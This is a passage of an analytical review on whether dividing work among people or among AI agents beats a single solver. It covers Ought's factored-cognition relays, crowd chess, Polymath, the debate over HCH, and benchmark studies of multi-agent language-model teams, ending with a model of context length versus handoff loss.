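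Groups can sometimes do better than this kind of calculation predicts. In an experiment that Laughlin and colleagues published in 2006, the letters A to J each stood for a different digit. Students proposed sums such as A + B, received the answer in letters, and tried to crack the code in as few rounds as possible. Groups of three, four and five did better than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs did no better than the better of two people working alone, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. Every sum gave the members evidence that they could all interpret the same way, so they could correct one another's reasoning as they went.

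### Assigning students to rooms

Groups may also have a larger advantage on some tasks than on others. *The Task Space* cites an early study of puzzle-solving teams by Husband (1940), who concluded that groups do better on tasks "requiring definite originality and insight", but not on predictable ones. But two puzzles usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what gives groups their advantage.

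*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by varying the complexity of a single puzzle. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and some assignments were forbidden, such as placing two particular students next to each other. The researchers made the puzzle more complex by adding students, rooms and constraints. All 1,200 participants first worked alone on puzzles of varying complexity, to measure their individual skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to solve similar puzzles either alone or in groups of three.

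The researchers compared each group of three with the best of three people who had worked independently. On complex puzzles, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, where efficiency is the score divided by the time taken. On simple puzzles, groups were less efficient than the best individual. The gains from working together began to exceed the process losses at a medium level of complexity.

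Groups also tried more solutions, and more varied ones, than people working alone, but the highest-scoring individuals still found better solutions than the groups did. In an MIT Sloan article, Almaatouq therefore advises managers to ask a group if they need a workable solution to a complex problem as soon as possible. Almaatouq adds that if they want the best possible solution and can wait, they may do better to ask several people separately and keep the best answer.

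This is some evidence that interdependence does not always put groups at a disadvantage. But the groups had not divided the problem the way factored cognition does. *Empirica*, a paper on the software they used, describes a shared screen on which participants could move students at the same time and discuss their choices in a chat window. Every participant could see all the rooms and constraints before moving a student.

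### Ten minutes each

Ought removed this advantage when it tested factored cognition on people. From September to November 2018, it had programmers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematical insight and a working program. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, then left their notes and code for another player who had not seen the problem. Ought estimated that one player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

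The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person. But the time varied widely between problems. Fifteen never had more than five players, and most of those unsurprisingly remained unsolved. One of the others had 41 players, who made a lot of progress but missed a mistake in one line of the code. The players on another came within 0.00000001 of the right answer.

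One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading took the whole ten minutes. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had asked for something specific, such as a fast test for prime numbers, which the participant could write without understanding the rest of the problem. In some relays, players began to mark which notes the next person could skip. Others spent whole turns tidying up.

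Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. It had not tested the two under the same conditions, and players might have improved with practice. Ben Goldhaber, who led the experiment, later said that the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. A trial that gave the same problems to one person for 90 minutes and to nine people for ten minutes each would have been much more informative.

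Buck Shlegeris, who had proposed the game, thought that building the visible part of a web application would take less than twice as long in relay, since the tasks come in an obvious order. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself, working ten minutes each, could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools. Each copy would have time to look up words in a dictionary, but a feel for French takes years to acquire, and nobody can pass it on in a note.

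### Judging film reviews in pieces

Ought's next published test involved checking arguments rather than solving problems. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that might undermine each step.

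Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw only one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed. For comparison, other judges saw the main claim with quotations but no subclaims, or the claim alone. Ought collected 2,722 judgments in total and analysed the arguments for 49 claims.

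The table shows the best results that Ought could get while keeping at least 80 per cent of the accepted claims true.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Someone who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time, so the arguments helped, but the figures in the table overstate how much. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. Ought chose the settings in the table after seeing the data. With two other settings it reported, accuracy for the divided arguments was 59 and 55 per cent.

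Dividing the argument further made hardly any difference. With subclaims, the judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one, which could easily be chance. Factored cognition depends on large trees of small steps accomplishing more than small trees, and this test could not show that two levels were better than one.

One error involved the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which seemed to support the claim. Anyone who read the whole review would have known that the activists were in their twenties, but the evidence was scattered over several passages, and a rebuttal could contain only 200 characters. Judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence. In eight of the nine false claims that they accepted under one setting, they overlooked that part of the claim had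 no evidence to support it.

True claims failed for similar reasons. A critic may spend a paragraph describing scenes that make a film sound good without calling it good, so no single sentence from the paragraph will persuade a judge. Ought thought larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words would help, but it had not tried either.

Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle. It also listed faults in the experiment: its employees wrote the claims and chose ones that suited a small tree, some judges saw more than one step of the same argument, and the instructions changed during the experiment. Anyone who had read the whole review, which takes a few minutes, could judge the claims easily. Arguments that no single person can read would be a much harder test.

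### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

Larger crowds have done much better when some of their members could follow the whole problem. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to play. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the opposing team, which Microsoft called the World. Each side had a day for each move, and the World played whichever move received the most votes. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but the game was close for most of that time, and he said he had never put so much effort into a single game.

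Chess analysis can be partly divided among people. Volunteers could each examine a different reply to a move, then report whether it seemed to win, draw or lose. Someone choosing between two moves needs those verdicts but not the analysis behind them. However, the moves have to follow one another, and there are far too many possible continuations to examine them all, so somebody has to choose which ones to analyze.

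Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who had won the US women's championship, did much of this for the World. She was one of four young players Microsoft appointed to recommend moves. She and a few helpers collected the analysis from the website's forum, where strong players and a group of Russian grandmasters contributed, and organised it into a single tree of variations. From the tenth move to the fiftieth, the World played what she recommended. At move 58 her recommendation did not appear on the website in time, and the voters chose a different move. The World resigned four moves later.

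Most of the 50,000 therefore only voted, usually for a plan that a small group had worked out. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, played an online crowd that had no such group, and won in 32 moves. That crowd also had no forum or official advisers and only minutes to choose each move, so we can't say whether its weaker organisation or the shorter time mattered more.

Krush still depended on the others. She was a much weaker player than Kasparov and very probably could not have held out against him alone for fifty moves, even with a day for each move. Kasparov also had the rare advantage of being able to read his opponents' public discussion. The game is good evidence that a crowd can strengthen a few people who hold the whole problem in their heads, but it is no evidence that the crowd could have managed without them.

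### A proof in the comments

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could do mathematical research in public, with anyone free to join. He had often seen collaborations make progress because different people know different things. Participants in what became the first Polymath project were to post small ideas as they occurred to them instead of working alone for days.

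Gowers chose a theorem about grids, the density Hales–Jewett theorem. On a three-by-three grid, you can mark at most six of the nine cells, or 67 per cent, without completing a row, a column or one chosen diagonal. Under the corresponding rule in six dimensions, the maximum is 450 of 729 cells, or 62 per cent. According to the theorem, this maximum share falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem in 1991 with advanced methods from another field, but Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

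After 37 days he announced that they had probably found a proof, and it turned out to be correct. In that time, 27 people had posted about 800 mathematical comments. They published the proof under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

Nobody had assigned the participants subtasks. Anyone could read every comment, and much of the progress came when one person saw how to use or repair another's idea. A handful of mathematicians, including Gowers and Terence Tao, did a large share of the work, and they followed the entire discussion and summarized it for everyone else. The project resembled an unusually open research group more than a set of workers with separate pieces. We also don't know how long Gowers or Tao would have needed alone.

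The work in a second discussion, on Tao's blog, was easier to divide. Participants found the exact maximum for grids of up to six dimensions, including the 450 cells above. The question for each grid was well defined, computers could do some of the work, and people could check a proposed answer without mastering the general proof. The Equational Theories Project, with its millions of small questions, was much more like this discussion than the search for the main proof.

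### Plans that workers cannot change

Companies that hire crowds online usually rely on a workflow specified in advance rather than on open discussion. The workflow breaks a goal into small tasks and sets out how results pass from one worker to the next. This suits jobs such as labelling photographs. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine asked why complex work has been so hard to do this way.

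In one study, 22 workers in six online teams developed websites, with each team following a workflow. The workflows helped people see who should do what. But workers discovered things along the way that called for a different plan, and the workflow often prevented them from changing course. For example, a designer who learns from a programmer that a feature won't work has to revise the design, which may also change what the next worker should do. If the designer's task is already finished under the workflow, nobody is assigned to make these changes.

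Retelny and colleagues argue that complex work always requires such adaptation, and that fixed workflows may therefore be fundamentally unsuited to it. Six teams working on one kind of project cannot establish such a general limit, but they do illustrate how a division of work that looked sensible at the start can become wrong because of what workers learn later, as happened to the engineers of Intel's Itanium.

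The obstacle was the fixed plan, since strangers hired online can do complex work under other arrangements. In the same year, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues described "flash organisations", in which online workers had roles, teams and managers, and could propose changes to the structure as they worked. Three such organisations produced software, a game and other products that earlier crowdsourcing methods had not managed to produce. The workers could talk to one another and learn about the project for weeks, so they worked much more like an ordinary firm than like Ought's relay.

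### The dispute over general factorisation

Firms divide complicated work every day, but John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are rather bad at it. His essay was a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, and he warned that his considered views were milder. He mainly criticized HCH, Christiano's imaginary tree of people who pass questions down to copies of themselves, which Wentworth called "The Infinite Bureaucracy".

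He saw Ought's relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Before the experiment, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had similarly predicted that the relay would need more than 250 hours to solve a problem that would take one person five hours. The participant's story is plausible but anecdotal. Ought's published account does not mention players who solved problems single-handedly, and it describes one problem where players quickly built on one another's work.

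The most useful part of Wentworth's argument is about what should count as success. A hundred people can do anything in a month that one of them can, because that person can do it alone. A group's success is therefore no evidence for factored cognition unless every member did only a small part. By this standard, the chess game and the Polymath project are much weaker evidence than their numbers of participants suggest, because Krush and Gowers each worked on the whole problem for weeks, whereas in HCH nobody gets more than an hour.

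Wentworth also gave the example of a company owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows contract law, but neither knows which facts the other needs. He therefore expected an owner who was also a lawyer to write a much better contract. He had seen the same thing with product designers and programmers. These are observations from his own career, but firms would profit greatly from a general solution, and he takes the problem's persistence as evidence that none is easy to find.

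He accepted that many problems divide well, and named assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But he argued that a plan to solve AI alignment by factorisation needs nearly all the subproblems to be divisible, and that one exception may make it fail. If there were fifty subproblems and each had a 95 per cent chance of being divisible, independently of the rest, the chance that all fifty were divisible would be only about 8 per cent. This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because an indivisible subproblem does no harm if one worker can solve it in the time available.

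A critic pointed out that nearly all of the most valuable start-ups have more than a hundred employees, which would be strange if dividing work achieved so little. Wentworth replied that success often leads to hiring rather than the reverse, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. Both could be right, since a firm may need one small group to invent its product and hundreds of people to sell and maintain it. An engineer in the discussion described design teams of ten that clearly outperformed any single member because they constantly explained things to one another until they all understood much of the project. He expected a hundred people with a tenth of the time each to fail completely.

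Another participant guessed from a handful of software projects that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so a hundred people produce ten times as much as one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more pessimistic about his own field, claiming that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that several of them together do not add up to one much better researcher. He bases this on experience, and nobody has measured it.

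Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI alignment, questioned whether evidence about firms applies to copies of one person. People in an organisation have different interests, so they conceal information, compete for credit and bargain. Economists attribute many of the inefficiencies of firms and markets to these conflicts of interest, and Dai noted that most of these inefficiencies would disappear from their models if everyone wanted the same thing. Real organisations also have to limit how many managers they employ, whereas a tree of copies could add as many coordinators as it needed. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth had not shown why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

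Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty lies in information. He had worked at start-ups where about twenty people generally wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The residents trusted one another, but they spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could safely do, until they put a price on risk and let everyone decide for themselves. Wentworth also worried that in a very large tree, the most persuasive answers would be passed up to the top, even if every copy was honest and doing its best.

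The experiments on hidden profiles partly support both sides. Language models failed to pool their facts even without conflicting interests, as Wentworth would expect, but a structured exchange helped greatly. That fits a reply by Shah, who argued that copies could develop an elaborate procedure for working together once and then all use it, while a firm has to train each new employee. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depended on the procedure, researchers should already be testing such procedures on people.

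He was also much more optimistic about factorisation in mathematics than in work that involves the physical world. Mathematicians satisfy Laughlin's conditions better than almost any other profession, and a blueprint lets them divide up a long proof. But the Polymath participants had no blueprint until the last weeks, and they found one by reading everything the others wrote.

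## Teams of AI agents compared with a single agent

Researchers can test AI systems in ways that nobody could test Krush or Gowers. They can give one agent and a team of agents the same task and tools, limit how much computation each side uses, and repeat the test hundreds of times. Even so, it is hard to tell what the extra agents contribute. A team of five uses five times as much computation if each member thinks for as long as a single agent would. Its members may also start with nearly empty contexts, and a person may have assigned the work in advance. If the team does better, any of these could be the reason, and a single agent with the same advantage might have done as well.

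### Six kinds of work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of a language model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The revised version of the study covers six benchmarks.

The agents worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an agent called the orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also message one another. Prompts and tools were the same for all, and each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent working alone.

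The table compares the success rates of two kinds of team with those of single agents. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means that the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
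| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did somewhat better than single agents at web research (by 9.2 per cent) and office tasks (by 5.6 per cent). On the planning benchmark, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and even the best, the hybrid, did 39 per cent worse. Across all teams and benchmarks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average.

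Kim and colleagues examined what the agents did on the two extreme benchmarks. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another a company's official filings, and another its operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent covered the same sources less thoroughly. The planning benchmark involves crafting an object in the game Minecraft, which a single agent could often do in three turns: look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object. Centralised teams gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, even though the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages also used part of a fixed budget, which left the crafting agent less for its own work.

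This fits the idea that teams do badly when steps must follow one another, but single agents also had a higher success rate in planning than in financial analysis. They already succeeded on more than half of the planning tasks, and Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. On the two benchmarks they added later, this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark. With only six benchmarks, though, it is hard to tell how much of the loss in planning came from the order of the steps and how much from single agents' high success rate.

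### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while centralised teams, whose orchestrator checks results before combining them, limited this to 4.4. Decentralised teams amplified errors by a factor of 7.8, and hybrid teams by 5.1.

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text that agents produced as they worked, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more tasks teams failed. Averaged over four of the benchmarks, independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time and single agents 53.4 per cent, so the teams failed 1.2 times as often. The estimate suggests that unchecked mistakes waste a lot of effort. However, once Kim and colleagues took other features of the teams into account, error amplification by itself had no statistically significant relation to success.

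They also fitted a formula to predict success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the size of the team and various measures of coordination. When fitted to part of the data and used to predict the rest, it had an R² of 0.373, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A much simpler formula with only general ability, number of tools and team size reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little. One reason may be that each measure had the same value for a given kind of team on every benchmark, so it could not reflect how well a team had coordinated on a particular task.

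The formula was better at ranking than at predicting scores. It picked the best way of organising the agents for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing, but these came from the same benchmarks as the rest of the data. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, they had trouble predicting its success rates.

The 45 per cent threshold is also less certain than the paper suggests in calling it the most robust finding. The term for it in the formula is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The term for the single agent's success rate remains significant, but this may mean little more than that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

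It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say that all systems had the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that centralised teams had almost the same success rate as single agents and about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Both statements can be true only if the tokens were counted differently, for instance if one count includes messages and the other does not.

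Dependence between subtasks may also matter during training. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) analyses how many examples language models need when they learn from rewards. As Anchan and Sen summarise the theorems, training several agents takes fewer examples than training one agent for the whole task if the subtasks are independent. If the subtasks depend on one another, errors spread between them and add a quadratic penalty, so a single agent needs fewer examples. The theorems cover only the number of training examples, so a team that needed more of them could still work well once trained.

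### The same amount of thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more directly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They counted only thinking tokens, the text a model produces while it reasons, and not the prompt or the final answer. A single agent could use the whole allowance in one go, while the members of a team had to share it. Each question required linking several facts, as in finding the birthplace of the founder of the company that built a certain ship.

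The experiment included five kinds of team. In the one most like a single agent, a planner divides the question into ordered steps, a different agent takes each step, and a final agent combines the results. In another, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other's answers. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Agents in sequence | Debate |
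|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela conclude that single agents were the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best at every token limit above 100. They set aside the results at 100 tokens because no system could reason usefully in so little space. Those results may also be misleading because the largest gap came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini models produced more visible thinking in teams than alone under the same nominal limit. With 10,000 tokens, debate nearly matched the single agent. The limits were only maximums, and single agents generally used fewer tokens than teams.

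The two approaches often succeeded on different questions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,000 tokens per question, only the single agent was right on 124 of the 1,175 questions, and only the sequence of agents was right on 72. The sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to answers the single agent never thought of, but it also tended to wander away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single agent was right, the correct answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 cases where only the sequence was right, so we can't attribute this simply to the handoffs.

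Tran and Kiela base their theoretical argument on the data processing inequality, by which a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it was made from. The argument assumes that an agent uses everything in its context, so they also tested contexts that were hard to use. They replaced 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the tokens with random ones. The single agent was ahead at 30 per cent, but the sequence of agents was clearly ahead at 70. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they deleted tokens instead, or added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent usually kept a small lead. Dividing the work seems to have helped most when the agents had to separate good information from bad.

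A theorem by Tang and colleagues seems to point the other way, but it is about the value of extra attempts and tells us little about dividing up work. In the theorem, a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a chain of steps gets longer. Anchan and Sen point out that the team gets several answers at every step without the extra attempts being counted, and that its members' errors are independent. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. It will complete 50 steps about once in 200 attempts. If five agents answer each step and a checker always recognises a correct answer when there is one, the team will complete the chain 99.95 per cent of the time. A single agent that could try each step five times, with independent errors and the same checker, would do exactly as well.

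### Teams designed by software and by experts

Who designs the team also matters. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six programs that design teams automatically, choosing the agents' roles and who passes what to whom. They compared these teams with a much simpler method called self-consistency, which runs one model on the same question five times and takes the most common answer.

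With GPT-5, self-consistency got 87.4 per cent of a set of difficult science questions right and cost $46. The six kinds of designed team got between 82.3 and 87.0 per cent right and cost between $38 and $832. Self-consistency also came first in web research and software repairs. The designed teams did better on very hard mathematics, where the best of them scored 38.2 per cent, compared with 33.9 per cent for self-consistency, but cost eleven times as much.

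Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that self-consistency generally does better than teams designed by programs, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Their results include exceptions. On the science questions, teams designed by one such program, DyLAN, beat self-consistency with two of the four models and cost less. Some of the highest costs also include a search for a good design, which a company might have to pay for only once.

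Many of the designed teams were effectively using self-consistency. AFlow, a program that searches for the best way to organise the agents, produced 14 final designs, and half of them only asked the same question three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN's teams, the members agreed immediately in more than 90 per cent of cases with GPT-5. Giving them expert roles such as physicist and chemist did not help, since a team of plain assistants scored one point higher.

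To see whether teams would do better on a suitable task, Jwalapuram and colleagues created 588 problems that are easy to divide. Each contains daily prices for several shares and a list of what two to six investors bought and sold. The question is which investor could have been the first, or the last, to reach a certain profit. For each investor, an agent has to find the right prices, work out the gains so far, calculate the share price that would reach the target, and look for the dates on which the share had that price. These steps can be done separately for each investor, and the results only need to be compared at the end.

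The researchers themselves designed a team for these problems. One agent reads the question and puts it into a standard form. For each investor, one agent finds the relevant prices and another does the calculations. An ordinary computer program assigns the work and compares the results.

| Model | Self-consistency | Best automatic design | Expert design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | no significant gain | 22.6% |
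| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 63.0% | 96.5% |

With GPT-5, the expert design cost $555 and self-consistency cost $478, a difference too small to explain a gain of nearly 40 points. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the expert design cost less than self-consistency.

GPT-4o gained nothing from the expert design because it kept making mistakes in finding prices and calculating, even on the separate subtasks. Given the number of investors in each problem, picking one at random would be right about 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-4o did no better than guessing with or without the design. As with MAKER's votes, the agents had to be accurate enough on single steps before the way they worked together could help.

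The GPT-5 result shows how much dividing the work well can achieve, but several things changed at once. The experts worked out the solution's steps in advance, gave each agent only the text it needed, and left the final comparison to a program that doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. Jwalapuram and colleagues did not test a single GPT-5 agent that followed the same steps with the same program and cleared its context before each investor. Such an agent might have done just as well, though more slowly.

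It is also unclear how much of the gain came from shorter contexts. The researchers estimate that the problems average about 4,300 tokens, which is short for GPT-5, but elsewhere they describe the material as more than 50,000 tokens long. If the lower figure is about right, the experts' plan probably mattered more than the shorter contexts.

### When a fresh start is worth a handoff

Anchan and Sen try to explain why these studies disagree. In their model, an agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up. Passing the work to a new agent with a nearly empty context avoids this problem, but the handoff may lose information. A single agent therefore does better on short tasks, and a chain of agents may do better on long ones.

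Their example is a ledger in which each step is to process one transaction. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is −ln(1 − ε), which is almost the same as ε when failures are rare. Losses are convenient because they add up: a chain with a total loss of *G* succeeds with probability *e*<sup>−G</sup>. Suppose the loss of a step rises in a straight line with the number of tokens *c* in the agent's context:

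$$g(c)=g_0+\lambda c$$

The next table lists the symbols and their values in the ledger example. Anchan and Sen chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *c*<sub>0</sub> | Tokens in the task statement | 1,000 |
| *k* | Tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
| *s* | Tokens in the note passed on at a handoff | 300 |
| *g*<sub>0</sub> | Loss of a step with an empty context | 0.002 |
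| λ | Extra loss for each token in the context | 0.000005 |
| *h* | Loss caused by one handoff | 0.02 |

At step *t*, a single agent has *c*<sub>0</sub> + *kt* tokens in its context. If a new agent took over for that step alone, it would have the task statement, the note and the new transaction, which come to *c*<sub>0</sub> + *s* + *k* tokens. The single agent's loss at that step is therefore higher by

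$$\lambda\left(k(t-1)-s\right)$$

With *L* steps in all, the chain of new agents needs *L* − 1 handoffs, each of which adds a loss of *h*. Adding up the single agent's extra loss from step 2 to step *L*, and subtracting the loss from the handoffs, gives the advantage of the chain:

$$(L-1)\left(\frac{\lambda kL}{2}-\lambda s-h\right)$$

This is positive when

$$L>\frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

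The crossover depth, the length at which the chain starts to do better, is the smallest whole number that is at least 2 and greater than the right-hand side. In the ledger example, λ*s* is 0.0015 and λ*k* is 0.002, so the right-hand side is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5 and the crossover depth is 22. The size of the task statement doesn't affect the crossover depth, because both systems read the statement at every step.

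Anchan and Sen show that for long tasks, each agent should do about √(2*h*/λ*k*) steps before handing over. That is 4.5 steps here, so handing over after every transaction is too frequent. The table gives the chance that every transaction in a ledger is right.

| Transactions | One agent | New agent for each | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
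| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

The single agent's total loss grows with the square of the ledger's length, because a longer ledger has more steps and the later steps are less reliable. The chains' losses grow only in proportion to the length.

If λ is zero, a longer context does no harm and every handoff only adds loss, so a single agent is always at least as good as a team. Tran and Kiela assume this in their argument, as do Ao and colleagues in their theorem about an ideal central decision maker. Anchan and Sen think it is also roughly true for short questions like those in Tran and Kiela's tests. With longer or more confusing material, λ may be large enough for handoffs to do more good than harm. In a third kind of case, such as GPT-4o's, the loss at each step is high even with a short context, and neither a single agent nor a team makes much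 progress.

A chain like this does not need several agents. The agents are copies of one model that work one after another, so a single agent could get the same benefit by writing itself a note and clearing its context every five steps. Anchan and Sen make a similar point about tasks with many separate branches, where a single agent that starts afresh for each branch avoids the same losses. A team could finish sooner by working on those branches at the same time, but doing so would not make it more accurate.

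### Testing the model on real ledgers

How quickly a model gets worse as its context grows depends partly on what counts as a mistake. Anchan and Sen gave the small open model gpt-oss-20b the same 100 arithmetic problems with different amounts of irrelevant text in front of them. It got about 5 per cent of the answers wrong whether the context held 107 tokens or 63,000. They also asked it, at the top of the context, to finish with a line in a certain format. It always did this in the shortest context but failed to a quarter of the time in the longest, although the number it gave in those cases was usually right. Someone with this problem could try repeating the instruction at the end of the context before building a team of agents.

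They then tested the crossover on ledgers, using the same model. The transactions included reversals and releases of money on hold, which refer to an earlier transaction without repeating its amount, so an agent has to remember the amount or find it in a note. A single agent worked through each ledger in one long conversation. In the divided system, a new agent took over every five transactions and started from a note listing the current balance, the open holds and the latest transactions.

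As its context filled, the single agent's error rate rose from 2.7 per cent of steps (under 2,000 tokens) to 71 per cent (over 36,000 tokens). To measure the effect of a handoff, Anchan and Sen had agents continue the same 100 ledgers from either the full history or a note. The agents with notes made fewer mistakes, but they also had shorter contexts. After adjusting for context length, the estimated loss from a handoff was 0.036, which lowers the chance of success by about 3.5 per cent. The 95 per cent interval, −0.10 to 0.18, includes zero, so the notes may have caused no loss.

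From these measurements they calculated that the divided system should start to do better at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. They compared the systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The table gives the calculated and observed rates for getting every transaction right, excluding percentage fees, and for copying every balance correctly at handoffs. They excluded the fees because a wrong balance makes all later fees wrong too.

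| Transactions | Calculated: single, divided | Observed: single, divided | Final balance right: single, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46%, 61% | 50%, 69% | 49%, 64% |
| 50 | 1%, 27% | 6%, 24% | 4%, 18% |
| 100 | 0%, 7% | 0%, 11% | 0%, 10% |

The divided system did better at all three lengths, and the calculation was never off by more than nine percentage points. This is good evidence that long contexts can hurt a model's performance more than handoffs do. It is weaker evidence for the crossover, because the shortest ledgers were twice as long as the predicted crossover length. The calculation predicts that a single agent does better on ledgers shorter than that, but nobody has observed this. The experiment covers only one small model, set to reason briefly, on one task. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the calculation after all the runs were complete, so it was not strictly a prediction,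 although it used no results from the divided system.

The budgets were not quite equal either. Each step had the same limit, but the divided system also wrote notes that did not count toward it, so on ledgers of 20 transactions it wrote about twice as much text as the single agent. On ledgers of 100, the two wrote about the same amount, but the single agent read ten times as much because it reread its growing history at every step. It also hit the per-step limit far more often. When Anchan and Sen excluded every ledger where either system had hit the limit, the divided system was still ahead, but only 12 of the longest ledgers remained.

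The experiment cost about ten dollars, so it would be easy to repeat with five or ten transactions and with stronger models. If a stronger model loses less accuracy as its context grows but still loses as much in handoffs, the crossover will come later, and a team that is worth having this year may be unnecessary for the same task next year.

### How large should a team be?

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models. Teams using the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents and worse with more. Decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven. Extrapolating from smaller teams, Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157 turns for a task that takes a single agent seven turns. If the ten agents had to share 4,800 tokens, they would have about 30 per turn, barely enough to pass on a result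 and too few to reason with. These figures are rough because the smaller teams also differed in how they were organised.

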